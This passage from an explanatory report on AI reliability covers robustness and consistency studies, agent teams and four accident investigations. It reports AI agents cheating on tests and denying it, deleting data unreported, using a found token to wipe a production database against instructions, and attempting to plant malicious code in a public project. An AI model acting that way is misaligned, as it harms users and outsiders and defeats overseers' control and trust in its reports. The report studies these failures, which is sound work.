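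Research on "high-reliability organisations" is one reply to Perrow's pessimism. Since the 1980s, scholars such as Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick have studied aircraft carriers and other dangerous operations that had few serious accidents. Their staff treated small irregularities as signs of trouble, had several people check the same thing, and investigated failures to improve the system rather than punish individuals. Kroll and colleagues accept that such habits can keep a system safe even when some components are unreliable. They add that extra checkers create coordination problems, and that an official critic achieves little if they cannot affect decisions.

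Their example from computing is site reliability engineering, which Google and other large platforms use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that, the team delays new features until the service is stable again. Senior managers can usually overrule the delay, but the engineers have deliberately made this hard to do. The method works well for outages, which cost the company money. A wrong answer that harms someone outside the company may cost it nothing, and Kroll and colleagues think such cases require regulation or other outside pressure.

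Perrow's followers and their critics have argued for decades about whether accidents are inevitable or good organisation can prevent them. The dispute continues partly because each side can explain almost any safety record, with Perrow's followers citing the disasters and their critics the long safe periods. Nuclear meltdowns are also too rare for statistics to settle it. AI allows a better test because thousands of organisations use the same few models and make many small errors with them. Researchers could take hospitals that use the same triage tool, ask a random selection to adopt high-reliability practices, and compare how many wrong rankings reach a patient in each group. This could show whether the practices stop ordinary errors, but it would provide less evidence about rare disasters, which may have different causes.

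## Controlled tests of AI errors and of their spread

In a controlled test, researchers give AI systems the same tasks many times, change one condition and count the errors. They can find out whether a system fails on the same cases every time and whether one system's error leads another to fail, both of which are hard to establish after an accident. Two of the unintentional failures in Microsoft's 2019 catalogue, distributional shift and common corruption, came from early tests of this kind.

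### Moved lava and foggy pictures

Jan Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described the lava test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). A simulated agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal, using a bridge over lava. It lost a point for every step, gained 50 for reaching the goal and lost 50 for touching the lava. The bridge stayed in the same place throughout training, but the researchers shifted it one square up or down for the test. Two standard learning methods of the time mastered the training map but did badly on the altered ones.

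In training, "follow this route" and "stay out of the lava" had earned the same score, so the scores did not push the agents to learn the second rule. More varied training helps, but slowly. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents on different numbers of levels of a simple video game. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000.

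Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the corruption test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and corrupted them in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths. They compared each classifier's error rate with that of AlexNet, a 2012 model that scores 100 on their scale, where lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used model from 2015, scored 76.7. It misclassified about 24% of the clean pictures and 61% of the corrupted ones.

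DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million pictures and released in 2023, scored 28.2. Fog and noise have become a much smaller problem, but the newest general-purpose models still make most of their elementary mistakes in vision.

### Average success and consistency

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Those within a family require the same skill but differ in names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

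Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on one try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers in a row. One mistake lowers the score on this measure sharply. A model that answers a question correctly in five of its six tries gets only a third of the credit for it, because five of the 15 possible sets of four tries exclude the mistake.

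The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged only 85.8% on the 16-answer measure.

| Model | One try | Same question, 4 out of 4 | Whole family, 16 out of 16 | 16 out of 16 if mistakes fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
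| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The last column is the one-try figure raised to the 16th power. All four models score much higher than that, because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% of them all four times, so when it fails a question, it nearly always fails it every time.

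Errors that a model makes every time are few but hard to catch. A user can detect an inconsistent error by asking twice and comparing the answers, but a repeated error will appear in both. If models keep becoming more consistent, repeated errors may make up a larger share of the errors that remain, and they affect everyone with the same kind of case.

Asking a different model may not help either. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three versions, which required the same reasoning, produced only 11 failures in total.

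A human checker has more to offer, because people and models found different tasks hard. Four people attempted the original question in each family with pen and paper. A single person was right 90.8% of the time, and the best models did better than that on one try. Across a larger set of 315 candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76%) and best on vision (84%). Models did worst on vision and best on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. Misperceived images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-answer score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision.

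Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. They also do not measure harm, since a mistake that is harmless when counting mugs could be serious when counting a patient's tablets.

The best evidence on the consistency of agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, comes from a Princeton University study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran agents based on 15 models five times on each task. One set of 165 tasks required searching the web and handling files. Another set of 26 simulated an airline's customer service, where the agent could change bookings and pay refunds. Results varied from run to run even though the researchers switched off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it.

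They define consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of runs. The first always completes four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth, so p is 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The second completes each task in four runs out of five, so p is 0.8 and its consistency is 0.36. An airline could give a human clerk the task that the first agent always fails, but this wouldn't work with the second agent, because any booking might go wrong.

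The 15 models came out over about two years. Accuracy rose considerably in that time, but Rabanser and colleagues found only a small improvement in their combined reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways of doing a task. Most agents handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when only the wording of the request changed. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the leading models in *Humanity's First Exam*, so the trend may have changed since.

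Faulty tests can also make an agent look unreliable. In the airline set, 24 of the original 50 tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys. On the remaining 26, agents' confidence matched their results much better, because the scoring no longer penalised them for being confident when they were right.

### Measuring how bad an error is

Rabanser and colleagues scored the severity of errors as well as their number, which few studies do. A language model checked the record of each airline conversation for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or changing a booking without permission. It graded each violation low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average grade of the violations. Recent models committed fewer violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common, and severe violations were rare.

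The formula can give very different agents the same score. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. One that commits a severe violation in 1% of its tasks also scores 0.99, although it does customers much more harm if it exposes their personal data. Because the severity scale stops at 1, the worst possible error counts only four times as much as a minor one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report frequency and severity separately, and leave safety out of the overall score so that good results on other measures can't hide a rare disaster.

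Small tests are unlikely to find a rare disaster. If a test runs 26 tasks five times each, an error that happens once in 1,000 runs has a 12% chance of appearing in the 130 runs. At an airline that handles 1,000 requests a day, the same error would happen about once a day.

### Guessing and cheating

The damage from a wrong answer also depends on whether the user has any warning. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

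A model with a low guessing rate can still give many wrong answers. Out of 1,000 questions, a model that can't answer 600 and guesses at 10% of those gives 60 wrong answers, the same number as a model that can't answer 100 and guesses at 60% of those.

Agents can also fail by cheating, which the 2019 catalogue calls reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, one of the 20 models tested, scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the lowest score as 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte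 file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

Cheating also makes other test results less trustworthy. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and audited the record of every run. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer from the test's own files. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but 37.1% of these passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes, the average was 26.1%. Earlier audits of hacking tests had found far less cheating, and one found it in only 0.3% of the logs.

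Telling the models not to cheat helped, but not reliably. The strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than before. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test. Kouremetis wrote three versions of the instructions and kept the tasks the same, so the comparison is good evidence of how prompts affect cheating. The rates may be specific to hacking exercises, where a web search often turns up a published answer.

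Low rates can mislead too, because a model that recognises an artificial task may behave better in the test than it would in real use, and its actions alone don't reveal whether this happened. Asking the model doesn't solve this. When the British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

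### When one agent sees another cheat

Tests of single agents don't measure what agents pick up from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid recorded the predictions and methods of analysis in advance. Each agent received a programming problem whose test included a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed. Agents were instructed not to tailor code to the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent failed the test or reported it. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the expected wrong answer.

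Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence, and team members with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 when it was removed.

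When a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In further experiments, agents saw the same cheat and only its label varied. In one of these, 96% of agents copied the cheat when it was labeled as accepted, but only 68% did when an added line said an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Agents copied cheats even when these were caught quickly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated anyway. Agents can no longer take a rejected cheat as permission, but they can still copy its working code for a test that no correct program can pass. To contain such an error, a reviewer may have to remove it from the shared record as well as reject it, though Vaid did not test removal.

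Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of warned agents cheated, compared with 20% when it had no label.

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. When the planted honest agents were silent, the share of cheaters rose to 30% within three rounds after the first copies appeared, but it stayed at 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

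The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because nobody assigned cheating neighbours at random. If some problems lead to more cheating than others, agents working on them will cheat more and also have more neighbours who cheat. The planted warnings don't have this weakness, because Vaid decided which networks received them.

The habit carried over to new work only under some conditions. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Starting a new conversation may therefore be a simple way to limit this spread, at least where the agents keep no shared memory.

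About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models reacted differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 17% of the time without such an example and 58% of the time with one, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This doesn't settle which company's models are safer, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The temptation to cheat was also stronger than in most work, because an honest agent could not pass. In most experiments, the first cheat was planted.

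Ordinary mistakes might spread differently, because copying them doesn't earn a pass. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment on this case, in which researchers planted a marked falsehood in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. In teams arranged as a chain, the falsehood advanced one agent at a time. Where agents hear from several others, repetition makes adoption more likely. If each message has an independent 30% chance of convincing an agent, three messages have a 66% chance. Planting the error in an agent's instructions probably makes it more persuasive than an ordinary slip, so the experiment is more useful for comparing team arrangements than for predicting how often errors spread.

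### How the arrangement of agents matters

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team. The tests used models from three companies and six sets of tasks, from financial analysis to software repair, in 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget, so a team couldn't do better simply by doing more work.

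| Arrangement | How errors might be caught | Tasks failed | Estimated extra work from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Only by the agent itself | 53.4% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Not at all: a program joins the agents' results without comparing them | 63.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | The agents debate until they agree | 52.3% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A lead agent assigns the work and checks it | 53.7% | 4.4 |
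| Hybrid | A lead agent checks, and the others also talk to one another | 54.8% | 5.1 |

The figures in the last column are estimates, based on the length of the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't show that independent agents multiply errors 17-fold or that a lead agent limits this to about fourfold. They are especially hard to interpret for independent agents, which don't coordinate. The independent teams failed tasks only 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and the other three arrangements failed about as often as one.

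Checks between agents therefore seem to prevent some harm from teamwork, but the type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centralised team 63.1%, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, a centralised team 28.2% and an independent team 17.0%. Making an object could take three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. A team split these steps among several agents and used up its budget on messages.

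Extra agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This was the study's most robust statistical result. The study tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind today's best. The best models now pass the 45% threshold on many more tasks. For these tasks, the result suggests that a company should add a second agent only if the work divides naturally or the second agent checks the first.

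Mixing different models, a common suggestion for avoiding shared errors, gave little benefit in a small trial. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher.

### Handoffs in ordinary language

Agents usually pass work to one another in ordinary sentences, which can leave out important facts and still sound complete. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, gives an example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney and a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office, as most travellers are,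 and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

The error arose because the summary omitted the departure airport and the class of travel, and the booking agent filled the gaps with its usual assumptions. Neither agent received a false statement. Reid and colleagues recommend a structured handoff, in which the chatbot must fill in a form with a field for each of these facts. The booking agent would see the two blank fields and ask about them before buying anything.

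A missing fact is easier to spot on a form than a wrong one. If the chatbot enters the wrong airport, the form is still complete and the booking goes ahead. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend checking the final result against the user's original request. The check should come before payment, or at least while the company can still cancel.

Errors made early in a chain of agents are especially harmful. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they inherited. Discussion among agents doesn't reliably correct such errors, because language models trained to be agreeable tend to shift towards their peers' apparent positions. Collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others'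 can reduce this effect.

It is unclear how many systems in use are exposed to such failures. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time and passed on the customer's original request in full, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Some coding tools, however, already started several worker agents on parts of the same job.

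## Investigations of single accidents

Controlled tests leave out much of what surrounds a model in use, such as passwords, company rules and the people supposed to monitor it. Accident investigators work backwards from one event through all of these. They reconstruct what the system did, second by second when the records allow it, and look for the safeguards that should have stopped the error. The harm in four well-documented cases ranges from the loss of a few hundred dollars to a death. The investigators include a small-claims tribunal, a federal safety agency, and companies and a government institute describing their own failures.

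### A refund rule at Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, lower fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong because Air Canada does not accept claims after the trip.

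There were two early chances to catch the error. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but Moffatt relied on the answer. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that the lower fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the call covered late claims. Moffatt bought full-price tickets for a total of C$1,640.36 and applied for the refund on 17 November.

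In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund but offered a C$200 coupon. Moffatt then took the claim to a tribunal in British Columbia, whose decision is the fullest account of the case.

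In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it owed the customer reasonable care, carelessly gave misleading information, and caused a loss to the customer, who reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. On this reasoning, the link to the correct page offered little protection, because it helped only customers who already doubted the answer.

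Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. He made two C$10 errors when adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour, so on his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.

The tribunal had to decide who should pay and did not need to establish why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada gave it no information about what kind of chatbot this was, so it is unclear how far the error could have spread. A fixed reply would have given the same wrong rule to every customer who asked the same question until the airline corrected it, whereas a language model might have given the next customer the right one. Nobody has published a count of other customers who received the wrong rule. Some may have paid the full fare and given up, since Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision on a few hundred dollars.

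### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, which was in control at the time. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

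The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, had the car's sensor data and video of the operator. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in unusual detail.

Uber's system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and predicted where the object would go from its class and its earlier positions. But whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It treated anything in the class "other" as stationary.

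| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
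| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

None of the sensors reported a fault. The woman was crossing the road the whole time, and her successive positions would have shown this, but the system discarded them each time it changed her classification. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to predict her movement, it assumed that she would travel along her lane, as most vehicles and bicycles do. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would have needed to track her steadily as a pedestrian to predict that she would cross, because it was not designed to expect that pedestrians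 might cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her that the delay had begun. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe.

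The car would probably have hit her even without the delay. The recorded speeds imply that it was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so a rough calculation suggests that removing the delay would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The system lost more time in the 4.4 seconds before the delay, when it had detected her but kept discarding the evidence that she was crossing.

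The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to prioritise conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's braking on while its own system was in control.

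The operator was the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show for the entire trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's log recorded no activity. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

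Her inattention was also a known hazard of the job. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and people monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB had already found that drivers had relied too heavily on automation in crashes of cars with driver assistance in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018.

Uber had weakened its protection against this hazard. It originally put two employees in each car, but removed one in autumn 2017, after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events. The change allowed it to run more cars. As Raji and Dobbe also noted, managers rarely reviewed the video of operators, although their occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The division had no formal safety plan and no safety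 department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators for this with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. But the software had no provision for jaywalkers.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. This ranking is partly a matter of judgement, because the same evidence suggests that any one of several changes could have prevented the death. An attentive operator probably would have prevented it, and Volvo's braking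 system might have. In Uber's simulation, a version of its software from six months later started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, objected to the word "accident" because the crash was predictable and avoidable. The crash was still an accident in the sense usually used in AI research, since nobody intended it.

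### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which held the live data those businesses depended on. Most of the evidence comes from two companies with a stake in the outcome. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

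The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April. Crane wrote that it took place on a Friday afternoon, the day after 23 April. Some reports give 25 April, including an article in the AI Incident Database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). But 25 April was a Saturday, and the article calls the day a Friday and also places the deletion one day after 23 April.

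According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when a login detail did not match what the system required. The agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and looked for a token, a long password that lets software give commands to Railway. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single command, which erased the database and its backups in nine seconds.

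| Point | Crane's account | What Railway or others reported |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion | The agent used a token it had found to delete the live database, although nobody had asked for this | Railway agrees |
| The token | Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do | Railway offered narrower tokens, but admits that its set-up process did not make the choice obvious |
| Confirmation | Railway's system asked for none | Railway agrees that the command took effect at once and could not be undone |
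| Backups | The deletion destroyed them, and the newest usable copy was three months old | They only appeared to be gone, and Railway kept further copies at another site |
| Recovery | Railway had no answer after more than 30 hours | Railway later recovered the database |

The dispute over tokens is partly about what it means to limit one. Abdelwahab describes tokens that can reach only certain projects or environments, and one limited to the staging environment might have protected the live database. Crane also wanted tokens that permit only certain operations, so that a token for web addresses could never delete data. Abdelwahab does not mention any tokens of that kind.

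Crane relied heavily on what he called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its instructions against destructive commands. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The record of the command is better evidence, and both companies agree on it.

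Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the error easy to reverse. A customer who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command by an older route that deleted data immediately. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab shows that Railway's software could delay a deletion or carry it out immediately, depending on the settings in the request. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent directly by software, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

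The data was recovered within days. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reported that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore it within an hour. That hour must have started when he stepped in, because Crane was still waiting more than 30 hours after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported the recovery, and noted that Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable statements.

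Some records still give the earlier account. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", and the article in the AI Incident Database describes weeks of reconstruction from a three-month-old backup. Anyone counting harm from these entries alone would mistake a temporary loss for a permanent one.

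On the Saturday, according to Crane, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had records of their bookings. He spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. A single command affected many people because it disrupted every business that relied on the database.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what the most capable AI models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave agents based on seven models a hacking challenge inside a simulated network and ran the challenge 122 times. Staff gave the agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

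On 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and reviewed the records. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions, all since 25 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions targeted real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The report appeared on 4 August, according to RANE's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026).

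The agents used internet access that the institute had given them. They did not break out of the test environment, unlike the OpenAI agents that escaped their containment in the same month. AISI gives four main causes:

- The agents kept searching for ways to complete the task. Nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone, but some of the ways they found involved deception.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible by permitted means. This is only part of the explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.
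- Internet access was open, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the runs as they happened. The institute had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models became more capable.
- The instructions did not forbid the agents to use the internet against outsiders. Before this incident, it was not clear that models with safety training needed such a rule.

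The institute had continued a risky practice after several generations of models passed without serious trouble. This resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, although here both the models and the staff's sense of what was safe had changed.

Alert people outside AISI limited the damage. A maintainer, who helps decide what code a project accepts, refused the malicious code. A member of the public who suspected another piece of code opened it only in an isolated environment. The agents also did not try to attack AISI's own systems. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though a few actions had limited effects outside the test. It concedes that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

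Whether this counts as an AI incident depends on the definition. It was only a hazard under the OECD's definitions, because it caused no known harm. The AI Incident Database could include it as a near miss, because the maintainer who refused the code was not involved in the test.

AISI was investigating itself, but its account is more credible because it had complete records of the runs and admits several mistakes. The institute also plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI cannot yet tell from the records when the agents recognised that they were acting on real people and not inside a fictional exercise. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* therefore describes the behaviour as "potentially deceptive".

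To address the causes it listed, the institute plans to restrict internet access, add monitoring that can block actions during a run, and check in advance that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

### The cases in the 2019 catalogue

No attacker caused any of these four events, so they all belong among the unintentional failures in Microsoft's 2019 catalogue, although it is harder to decide which entry fits each one.

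| Case | Closest entry | What fits | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Incomplete testing | A comparison of the chatbot's answers with the fare rules would have exposed the error | The airline admitted the error but refused to pay |
| Tempe | Natural adversarial example | A person pushing a bicycle confused the classifier without any attacker | Discarded positions, disabled brakes, a lone operator, weak supervision |
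| PocketOS | Side effects | The agent destroyed data while trying to fix another problem | A token with broad permissions, immediate deletion, backups deleted along with the data |
| AI Security Institute | Side effects | Agents acted against outsiders while pursuing a goal | Open internet access, no live monitoring, faulty instructions |

"Incomplete testing" does not explain the Tempe crash well, because Uber's tests had already shown that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, and the company did not build this into the software. The discarded positions and the one-second delay were also design decisions, not patterns that a model had learned from data, so retraining the classifier alone would not have removed them.

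The PocketOS accident fits the label "side effects" well. The database resembles the vase in the robot's path, an example that Siva Kumar and colleagues took from earlier research. Changes outside the agent would have been more dependable than improving its goal to avoid such damage, which is the fix the label suggests. Railway would have rejected the same command if the token had worked only for web addresses. PocketOS would have had two days to undo the command if it had gone through the website's route.

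The British institute's test raises a problem for the catalogue's main division. In the test, models acted against people and their software although nobody had attacked the models, and the catalogue has no entry for this. Even its entry on supply-chain attacks covers only attacks by humans on models.

The remaining items concern permissions, missing safeguards and organisations, and they largely determined how much harm followed. Leveson's theory of accidents as failures of control describes them better than a list of model failures does. The institute's agents did less harm than Uber's car partly because a reviewer checked their code before it reached users, while Uber had removed or weakened every safeguard against its software's errors on the road.

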